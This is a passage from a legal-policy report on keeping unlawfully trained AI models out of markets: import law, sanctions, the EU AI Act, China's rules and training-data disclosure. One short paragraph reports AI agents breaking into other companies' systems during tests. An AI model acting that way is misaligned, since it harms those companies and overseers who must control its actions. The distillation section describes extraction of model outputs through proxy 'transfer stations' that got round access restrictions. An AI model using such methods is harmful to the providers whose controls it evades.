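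The full court declined in 2016 to rehear *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (Beise, 2016). In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, but Fues and Garg doubt this will revive the ITC's position. The appeal judges had refused to defer to the agency anyway, and the Supreme Court now puts more weight on what a statute's words meant when Congress passed it.

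The majority noted that the files had not arrived on a physical medium such as a thumb drive, so the legal result for a model can depend on how it enters the country. The table assumes that the complainant has proved an unfair act.

| How an American shop gets the model | Could the ITC stop it? |
|---|---|
| It downloads the weights | No, because a download is not an article |
| It uses the company's website, and the weights stay in B | No, because only photographs and answers cross the border |
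| It receives the weights on a hard drive | Probably, but the company could simply offer a download instead |
| It buys an imported camera with the model inside | Probably, and this is the most practical target |
| It buys an imported camera and downloads the model later | Perhaps, if the company induced the shop to infringe an American patent or similar right |

The last row is based on *Suprema v. ITC*, another 2015 decision. Suprema made fingerprint scanners abroad, and an American customer added software that led to patent infringement. The full Federal Circuit ruled six to four that the ITC could act against the scanners because Suprema had encouraged the infringement. Fues and Garg think the same argument could work against imported hardware that Americans later combine with AI software. The argument would do little for the people in A, because it requires the shop's download to infringe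 an American right, and they object to how the company got their pictures.

Copyright owners could still have trouble blocking a model that arrives inside a physical device. Fues and Garg imagine an imported guitar amplifier with software trained on hundreds of copyrighted songs to compose riffs. The amplifier is plainly an article, but they think the training would probably count as fair use under *Bartz*, so a complaint might succeed only if the amplifier reproduced the songs.

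*Bartz* doesn't protect a developer that acquired pirated songs. But Section 337's copyright clause covers "articles that infringe", so the complainant would still have to show that the amplifier itself infringes. Getty faces much the same obstacle under the British import rule.

The complaints since 2025 haven't tested any of this. Fues and Garg count at least five about AI products in 2025, and their examples are all hardware, including chips, routers, cables and devices that record brain activity. No bill in Congress appears to extend "articles" to downloads. Rep. David Schweikert's office announced a reform of Section 337 that would make exclusion orders harder to get, by requiring complainants to show a stronger connection to American production and the ITC to consider the public interest before it excludes a product.

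### The Kaspersky ban

The US Commerce Department has a power that does cover software. In June 2024 it banned Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, from supplying antivirus products to people in the US. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September. Customers who kept using the software faced no penalty, but without updates it would soon become much less useful.

The US Commerce Department's power comes from a 2019 executive order on information technology from foreign adversaries. The order covers buying, installing and using technology as well as importing it, so it can apply even if nothing physical crosses the border. The department can penalise the supplier and the American companies that resell its products, so it doesn't rely on customs officers. It could use the same method against a model, whether customers download the weights or use the model through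 a website.

But the department must find a risk to national security. Its case against Kaspersky was that the Russian government could use the company to collect Americans' data or put malicious code on their computers. The department did not have to show that Kaspersky developed its software unlawfully. It could ban a Chinese model trained entirely on licensed data, but if B were Japan, it could not use this power against the face recognition company, however many pictures the company had stolen.

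A bill proposed by Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, would put this power into a statute. The committee's summary of the bill, *The ICTS Supply Chain Security Act* (2026), gives two conditions for a ban. A listed country such as China or Russia must control the supplier, and the deal must threaten American systems or national security. The bill would exempt open-source software meant for the public, which it defines as software whose human-readable source code is fully available. Weights are not source code, so it isn't clear that a published model would qualify.

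The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a similar power over devices. It must approve most equipment that emits radio signals, and it keeps a "Covered List" of equipment it considers a security risk. Under some recent listings, manufacturers can't import or sell new device models without a waiver, according to a report published by JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency. A wireless camera could be listed because of who made it, but it is very unlikely to be listed because of the photographs used to train its software.

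### Chinese models trained on American ones

Americans have recently been complaining about tainted models too. The dispute concerns *distillation*, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to respond similarly. Developers often use this standard technique to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but American companies generally forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

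In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

According to the agencies, the companies got around American firms' geographic restrictions by sending requests through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. A White House official had already made that accusation in July (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

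Some details don't fit together well. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and link it to R1 and V3. Yet their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, though it may have used them for later versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and run. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they would matter if a government wanted to bar a particular model because of what its developer had copied.

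Congress has responded with several proposals. The main one in the House, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would require the government to identify and publicly name foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks." Officials would then consider whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze their American property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS.

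*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, describes a Senate bill with a similar mix of export controls and financial sanctions. Another bipartisan bill, from October, would have the government's standards agency develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

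The House bill doesn't ban the resulting models, and Hagerty's office doesn't describe a ban in the Senate bill. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but it wouldn't stop an American company from downloading Kimi. Freezing Moonshot's property would go further, because Americans could no longer pay it for hosted access.

Sanctions are much less suited to stopping a free download. They would be based on an emergency powers law that doesn't let the president block imports of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped the Commerce Department from banning TikTok. An American who wanted to use a published model could argue that its weights are informational materials too, although a court might well regard them as software.

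Many copies of Chinese open-weight models are already in the United States. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that they are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It recommended penalising illicit extraction. As of mid-October, the government had not put any of the developers on the Entity List over distillation. It was relying more on technical defences and on limits to what public bodies may buy, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

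### Is breach of terms of service enough?

The agencies describe the Chinese companies' conduct mainly as a breach of terms of use. The company in B did something similar when it copied photographs from a social network that prohibited copying. Such a breach carries little weight on its own under existing import laws. The Lacey Act covers violations of wildlife and plant laws and regulations, not breaches of private contracts. The forced-labour law is about working conditions. The Commerce Department doesn't need a breach of any kind to act against foreign software.

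Section 337 is less clear. In *TianRui*, the employees' duty to keep the process secret came from a code of conduct and, for eight of the nine, a signed agreement. Breaking these private promises mattered only because it made the use of the process a misuse of trade secrets. A chatbot's answers are harder to call secrets, since the company sends them to anyone who pays. An American developer might argue that the secret is the ability behind the answers, which it tries to protect with access controls and contracts.

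The argument would also matter outside Section 337, because IAPS suggests considering sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which applies to significant theft of trade secrets. Even if the developers won that argument, the ITC couldn't block a model download.

The House bill would give terms of service much more force. Its definition of a model extraction attack covers bypassing access controls and using fraudulent accounts, but it also covers breaking terms that forbid customers to train other models on the outputs, even if the customer deceives no one. A Canadian student who pays for a chatbot under their own name and trains a small model on its answers, against the terms, could qualify for the public list. The bill applies to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only to companies from China or Russia.

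The bill has drawn criticism even from people who want Congress to act. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls it a strong starting point that needs changes to protect legitimate research. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports the objection that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A company could change which acts are sanctionable by editing its website. The suggested alternative would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, with a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the list. This narrower definition would still cover most of what the agencies allege, but not what the student did.

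The bill protects only American-owned AI models with private weights, so it would do nothing for the social network or the people in A. Congress would have trouble extending that protection to them. Many websites forbid scraping in their terms, and American developers have scraped the web on a huge scale. If breaking a website's terms were enough to keep a model out of a country, other governments could use the same rule against Claude and GPT.

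## Can lawful training data be made a condition of selling a model?

A government can also regulate the sale of a model instead of the original data collection. Anyone who offers a model in C would have to meet C's standard for training data, wherever the training happened. C doesn't have to punish the company in B or ask B's courts for help, because it controls its own market. The rule can also cover hosted access and downloads, because it applies to offering a model and doesn't require a physical import.

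The EU and China already have rules of this kind. They set different standards, and neither clearly requires a seller to have obeyed the law of the country where it collected the data.

### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. These are models that can do many tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots. Since August 2025, each provider has needed a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights", including by identifying and respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. The duty also covers developers that publish their weights under an open-source licence.

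The duty wouldn't apply to the face recognition company, because its model does only one thing. Suppose again that it had copied people's posts from A and trained a chatbot on them. To sell the chatbot in the EU, it would need a copyright policy, which might protect people's copyright in their posts but would not protect their personal data. Article 53 doesn't cover breaches of A's privacy law, and the GDPR often doesn't apply when a foreign company collects the data of people outside the EU.

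Article 5 of the AI Act comes closer to privacy. It forbids anyone to sell or use AI systems that build face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The ban fits Clearview's business well, but it fits the invented company poorly because that company's product compares faces and doesn't collect them. The Commission's February 2025 guidance also excludes from the ban databases that a developer uses only to train or test a model, without identifying anyone in them.

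Under Recital 108, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, checks whether a provider has met its duty to have a copyright policy without examining the training data work by work. A provider with a sensible policy could therefore comply even if its training data included some infringing books. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, finds it unclear whether providers must fully comply with copyright law, make reasonable efforts or merely have a formal policy, but thinks the wording requires some real compliance. Breaking the duty can lead to a fine under the AI Act, but it isn't automatically copyright infringement.

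### Does the duty follow training done abroad?

Under Recital 106, any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should meet the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training happened. Legislators did not want a company to gain an advantage in Europe by training under weaker rules elsewhere. The law firm Freshfields says the apparent aim was to prevent a "race to the bottom".

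However, these words are in a recital. An EU law opens with numbered recitals that explain its purpose, followed by articles that impose duties. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself or override an article. Scannell (2025) points out in *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions* that Article 53 doesn't mention training abroad.

Quintais, whose paper was part of a research project that Meta and Google supported financially, considers this a serious defect. The paper gives the example of a company that trains a model in Japan and then sells it in the EU. EU copyright law doesn't govern copying in Japan, so a company that obeys Japanese law has broken no European copyright rule. If Article 53 only requires a policy to comply with the copyright law that applies, the Japanese training can't breach it, and the recital would add a duty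 that the article doesn't contain.

Supporters of the wider reading treat the duty as a condition of entering the market. The AI Act covers providers wherever they are based, and the company has chosen to sell in Europe. They can also argue that Article 53 doesn't limit the duty to training in the EU, so the recital only clarifies it. The wider reading at least extends the duty to the many leading developers that train their models in the United States. Rosati adds in *Infringing AI* that it is artificial to separate data mining from offering a model, because developers do the first as a step towards the second. Quintais replies that European copyright law does separate them, because copying works and offering a finished model involve different rights.

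Some scholars have suggested a compromise in which the duty covers foreign developers that scrape websites on servers in the EU. Quintais doubts that this would work. Many websites store copies of their pages on servers around the world to load faster, and nobody may be able to tell which server supplied a particular page.

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the question soon. In *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Gemini, Google argued at the hearing that Hungarian law could not apply to training done elsewhere, according to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training outside the EU but calls the whole subject hypothetical in this case. According to the CJEU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, so the Advocate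 General advised the judges to reject the questions about training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists two more Hungarian cases on generative AI pending at the Court.

Whether or not EU law covers training done abroad, the standard it would set for foreign developers may be fairly mild. According to Cornelißen's summary of the opinion in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar believes the EU's exception for text and data mining normally permits training on protected works, but not on works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. On that view, a developer in California could comply with European law without buying a licence for everything it copied.

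### The code of practice

Providers can show that they meet the duty by signing a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its copyright chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), commits signatories to five measures. They keep and follow a copyright policy. Their crawlers don't bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and they skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as repeat infringers on a commercial scale. Signatories obey opt-outs in robots.txt, a file in which site owners state what crawlers may copy, and in other widely used formats. They also try to keep their models from reproducing protected works, and they accept complaints from copyright owners.

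Some conduct in earlier disputes would clearly fall short of the code. Suno, for example, circumvented YouTube's rolling cipher to get its songs. But the code has a gap for data that someone else collected. The third draft had a measure on finding out about protected content that the signatory had not crawled itself, and the final version dropped it. A developer that buys a finished dataset therefore promises less than one that scrapes the same pages.

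The code doesn't settle the question of training abroad either. Quintais notes that the third draft removed earlier references to Recital 106 and suggestions that signatories would voluntarily apply European rules elsewhere. The promises about crawlers could apply worldwide, because they contain no geographical limit, or only in Europe, because they implement a European law.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 53 and show its compliance another way. Signing doesn't protect a company from copyright owners' claims, and the Munich judges in *Suno* held that the AI Act's copyright duties don't replace the owners' permission.

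### Has the Commission used its powers?

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, including through access to its source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with Article 53 or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine.

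Article 93 doesn't expressly limit withdrawal to dangerous models. In theory, the Commission could take a chatbot off the market because its provider had no proper copyright policy, if this was "necessary and appropriate". The provider would probably argue that the Commission should first ask it to adopt one.

So far the Commission has requested information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered copyright compliance as well as safety and cybersecurity, but did not name the companies (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

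Attention has since moved to AI agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these incidents as the first real test of the rules, while *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. There is no public sign that the Commission has fined a provider or restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model over training data.

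The powers are only four months old, and providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, they don't have to retrain such a model or make it unlearn data if that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult, as long as they disclose and justify not doing so. The condition of sale therefore does little about unlawfully collected data already used to train older models.

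Copyright owners can't sue under the AI Act. They can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool and a separate one for whistleblowers, but the Commission decides whether to act.

### China's rule on lawful sources

China's rule is broader than the EU's. Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 7 requires providers to use "data and foundation models with lawful sources". Providers must also respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for any personal information they use. Because the rule covers foundation models, a company can't avoid it by building its service on a tainted model that somebody else trained.

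The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, including those from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can tell the relevant bodies to take "technical measures", which could include blocking it. Companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt. If C were China, the company in B could not offer ordinary users a chatbot trained on the posts from A unless it met the rule, but a Chinese firm could probably use the same model for internal research.

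The Measures don't define a lawful source. They refer to Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so a Chinese official would start with those rather than A's law. China's personal information law covers foreign companies when they offer products to people in China or analyse their behaviour. It doesn't generally protect people in A from a company in B. An official could still argue that stolen data has no lawful source anywhere, since the lawful-source requirement doesn't mention Chinese law, but the Measures don't require officials to apply foreign law.

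In China, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 told providers to keep licences or collection records for their data, and not to scrape data that its owner had marked as off limits. A provider without these documents can therefore fail the assessment before launch, without the regulator having to prove what data the provider took.

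China has taken some enforcement action against unlawful training data. In April 2025 the CAC announced a campaign against the misuse of AI whose targets included developers that trained on data from illegal sources or on material that infringed other people's rights. It later reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, but that figure covers all kinds of violations. There is no well-known case in which China kept out a foreign model because of how its developer obtained the training data. The main American chatbots don't officially operate in China, so regulators have had little occasion to do so.

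### Proposals in Brussels, London and Delhi

The European Parliament's March 2026 resolution on models trained abroad has no legal force. A binding article to the same effect would answer the objection that Recital 106 is only a recital, but it would not answer the deeper objection that copyright should follow the place of copying. The Commission would have to propose the article, because Parliament can't propose legislation. The Commission held a consultation on copyright, including the use of protected works in AI, which closed on 3 November 2026 (The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026)). It has not yet committed to a law on foreign training.

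Britain came closer to legislating. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted for an amendment by Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, that would have required the operators of web crawlers and general-purpose models with links to the UK to obey British copyright law wherever the copying took place. This would have closed the gap that Getty later encountered in court, because it applied to the developer's conduct whether or not the model's weights contained a copy. The government used its Commons majority to remove the amendment, and the resulting Act only required ministers to report on copyright and AI. In their March 2026 report, ministers dropped their earlier preference for an opt-out system and put off changing the law while they gathered more evidence.

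An Indian government committee proposed royalties instead of a ban. Under its working paper of December 2025, developers would receive a compulsory licence to train on any copyright work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties once they earned money from the model, and a central body would distribute them. Selling a model would therefore create a debt, which is much easier to enforce against a company with Indian customers than an order to delete weights. But the licence wouldn't excuse the use of a pirate library, because it would cover only lawfully accessed works, and it would do nothing for people who object on privacy grounds. The paper was a consultation document and has no legal force.

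### Is this one country exporting its law?

A condition on sales in one country can change what a developer does everywhere. If an American company respects European opt-outs in its only training run, American users also get a model trained without those works, although American law might have allowed their use. Supporters can answer, as the judges did in *TianRui*, that the company remains free to sell another version at home. That answer is weaker for a language model that costs $100 million to train than for the railway wheels in that case, because another version could require a second training run.

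Requiring lawful training data usually creates little conflict with the laws of countries that permit training. Japanese law allows developers to train on many protected works but doesn't oblige them to, so a company can obey both Japanese and European rules by leaving out works whose owners have opted out. The laws would conflict directly only if one country required what another prohibited. Still, the burden grows with each country that adds its own condition. A developer might have to respect opt-outs for Europe, keep collection records for China and pay royalties in India.

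C could avoid imposing its own standard abroad by enforcing the law of the country where the data came from. The EU takes this approach in its deforestation regulation, which covers products such as coffee, cocoa and timber and whose start it has postponed twice. Sellers must show that producers obeyed relevant laws in the country of production, including laws on land use and human rights. A similar rule for training data would help the people in A most directly. But legislators would again have to decide which foreign laws deserve support, so they would need to list the kinds that count, such as laws on consent to the use of biometric data.

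Foreign governments could also challenge such a condition under trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally bar members from treating imported goods worse than their own, and many members have made similar commitments for services. It is unsettled whether the rules for goods or those for services cover a downloaded model. The EU's copyright duty applies equally to Mistral in Paris and OpenAI in San Francisco, which would help the EU defend it. The United States could reply that the burden falls mostly on American companies because they train most of the leading models. But without the duty, Mistral would have to respect copyright holders' opt-outs when training in France, while an American rival could ignore them and sell in the same market.

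WTO judges have accepted conditions on how foreigners make their products. The United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because the United States had applied it rigidly and had treated some countries better than others. In 2001 it accepted a more flexible version that let countries use other equally effective methods. A condition on training data would be easier to defend if it let developers prove compliance in different ways. One exception in the trade rules covers measures that secure compliance with a country's laws, explicitly including copyright law. It would fit a condition based on C's own copyright law better than one based on A's privacy law.

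A WTO case might settle little in practice. The Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses can often block the result by appealing. American tariffs are the more immediate threat, as the petition over Coupang showed.

### Would developers stay away?

Developers can also refuse to sell. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from European companies and individuals, but let Europeans use products that contained them. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. It was then in a dispute with data protection regulators over training on Europeans' posts, so the episode is better evidence of how developers respond to privacy law than of how they respond to Article 53. It does show that a large company will sometimes give up part of a market.

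Whether that makes sense depends on the size of the market. Suppose the earlier developer, which spends $100 million on training and earns $20 million a month, gets 20% of its profit from the EU. Suppose too that leaving out works whose owners have opted out would make the model 2% less profitable.

| Choice before training | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Sell one model without the opted-out works everywhere | $14.4 million |
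| Train a second model for the EU | About $103 million |
| Train on everything and stay out of the EU | $144 million |

Complying everywhere is by far the cheapest choice, and the same developer would probably comply for the EU even if the loss in quality were several times greater. But if it learned of the condition only after training, a second model for Europe would cost about $122 million, including five months of lost European profit. That is not much less than the cost of leaving the EU market, so legislators who want developers to comply should announce the standard well before they enforce it.

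A small country has much less influence. If it provided 1% of the developer's profit, leaving would cost the developer only $7.2 million over three years, half as much as giving up the opted-out works. The country's users would lose the model, and the developer would go on copying those works. A small country might do better to adopt the same condition as a large market, since developers that already meet it there could sell to the small country at little extra cost.

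## What records could show where training data came from?

An inspector from C who visits one of the shops will find a file of weights but no list of the training photographs. A condition of sale, or any other rule about training data, is useful only if someone can establish what data the developer used and how it got them. Apart from testing the model, the only way to do this is to find records, and the company in B has deleted the most important one.

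If C is in the EU, the company doesn't have to publish the summary of training content that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant because they cover systems that identify people at a distance from their faces. They require the provider to document where the training data came from, but they apply only from December 2027. The chain of shops might count as the provider, since it built the system from a downloaded file and its own cameras, and it would then have to describe photographs it never saw.

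### What the EU's public summaries reveal

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they give the weights away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires more detail for some sources than for others.

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
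|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of any dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from copyright owners | Whether it has licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages it crawled itself | Its crawlers, the dates, and the largest 10% of domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) |
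| Output of other AI models | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that it used |

The provider also ticks a box for the amount of data. For images the middle box runs from one million to one billion.

The developer in the earlier example, whose 10 trillion tokens included 10 billion from pirated books, could easily avoid naming the source. If all its text came from public datasets, it would have to name only those with more than 300 billion tokens. If it bought the books from a broker whose collection isn't publicly known, it would have to give only a general description. It would probably have to name the pirate site only if its own crawler had copied the books from there.

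Published summaries are vaguer than the template allows. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) both describe private datasets as "data spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts" and name no supplier. The template calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", and xAI's categories are nearly identical. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and xAI names none.

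OpenAI discloses that it used more than a billion images, some of them from public sources, which doesn't tell a photographer whether it copied her website. Its other disclosures are more useful. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, which suggests that somebody else collected the earliest pages. It also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, so if a court found one of those models tainted, claimants would already know that GPT-6 Astra had learned from it.

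*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers also failed to say which version of Common Crawl they had used. Each version is dated, so a website owner who knew which one was used could look up which pages it contained. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.5 get grades around C, while the best grades go mostly to small developers such as the Swiss AI Initiative.

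*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) uses up to 242 questions to grade how well providers filled in the template for these summaries. The grades can't show whether a provider's data was lawful. Bria 3.2 received high grades partly because its developer reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 received low grades. Asked about training on public data, Microsoft had answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

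The AI Office can fine a provider for filling in the template incorrectly but, as with copyright policies, it won't check individual works. The European Commission only recommends that providers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they scraped a given domain. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that owners still have to prove in court that the developer used their content, and warns that the summaries could expose providers to legal claims in other countries. That risk gives a developer's lawyers a good reason to keep the summaries vague.

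### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI available to Californians, so it wouldn't apply to a face recognition model. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court as saying the law requires a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve topics. Some of these are more specific than the EU's template, such as whether the datasets include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.

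In their first disclosures under California's training data statute, OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Anthropic's *Model training notice* is similarly general. It mentions "non-public datasets obtained from businesses" but doesn't name the businesses.

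xAI is trying to have the law struck down. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes claims under three constitutional amendments, including the First, which protects free speech. The Fifth Amendment claim matters because the government may not take private property without compensation, and xAI regards information about its data as a trade secret. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an American policy group, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people.

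A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend California's data disclosure law, and xAI appealed. In July, the state's attorney general argued that the law regulates only commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). This matters because American courts give governments more freedom to require factual statements from sellers than from other speakers. CAIDP expected the appeals court's opinion later in the year.

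### Records that someone can demand

Lawsuits have revealed much more than disclosure laws have. In an American case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found from the evidence that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs obtained internal messages about Meta's use of Library Genesis, in which an engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right".

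Proof of downloading isn't proof of training, though, and no trial tested Anthropic's statement that it used neither collection for a commercial model.

To prove that a model was trained on their material, claimants usually need to search the training data. Authors who sued OpenAI agreed in 2024 to examine its training data on a computer without an internet connection at the company's San Francisco office. The *New York Times* and other newspapers searched on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI provided. Their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the results saved on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers' team had to repeat a lot of work.

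The judge normally issues a protective order that limits who may see what the lawyers find and bars its use for other purposes. A regulator in C therefore couldn't get the newspapers' notes just by asking.

A European data protection authority can order a company to provide information and can inspect its premises and equipment. The AI Office can demand a provider's technical documentation, which must cover where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. The documentation is far more informative than the public summary, but the Office keeps it confidential, and many open-source models are exempt. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A false or misleading reply can lead to a fine.

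Records in another country are harder to get because an authority generally can't search a server there without permission. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, a court can ask a foreign authority to collect evidence, but many member countries refuse requests for the broad disclosure that American lawsuits involve.

Access to the company's records depends heavily on which country B is. If B were the United States, an American court could use 28 U.S.C. 1782 to order the company to provide evidence for a case in C. If B were China, a 2021 law would require the company to get the government's approval before giving a foreign court or law enforcement agency data stored in China.

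South Korea's financial regulator got around the problem by inspecting Kakao Pay, the local company, and reading its contracts with Alipay. The regulator in C could start the same way, by inspecting the shops.

| Record | Who would have it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, invoices and sales messages | The shops in C | What the company claimed about its photographs |
| Scraping software and lists of accounts | The company in B | Whose photographs it copied |
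| Storage and computing bills | The company's suppliers | How much data it held, and when |
| Logs of visits to its site | The social network | Bulk copying from the company's addresses |

The only records the regulator can easily get are the shops' papers, which may contain nothing more than an assurance that the photographs were lawful. The social network is a more promising source. It has a reason to help, because the company broke its terms of use, but it may not keep logs for long. So a request in C probably wouldn't expose the copying unless the network had noticed it or a former employee talked.

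### Who has to prove it

A copyright owner normally has to show that the developer used a particular work. In the *Like Company* case, Szpunar was prepared to presume that Gemini had used the publisher's articles to answer questions, but not that Google had trained on them.

In data protection cases, the company bears more of the burden of proof. Under the GDPR, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies. If country B were in the EU, the authority would only have to establish that the company had processed the photographs, and the company couldn't defend itself by saying it had deleted the evidence of consent.

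German courts can also require a defendant to explain facts that only it knows, once the claimant has made a plausible allegation. A defendant that simply denies the allegation may lose on that point. In GEMA's case against Suno, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs, and the disclosure the court ordered is mainly for calculating damages. A developer would be much more likely to deny training on an unknown photographer's work.

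American judges can penalise a party for destroying evidence. If a party deleted electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party. But the duty to preserve records begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable, and the company in B deleted its photographs before anyone complained.

Several proposals would make it easier to prove use:

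- The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for its training records. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work.
- A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 proposed presuming use whenever some indication made it plausible. The developer could then try to prove otherwise.
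- In his 2025 draft of the European Parliament's resolution on copyright and AI, Axel Voss proposed a presumption against developers that did not meet their transparency duties.

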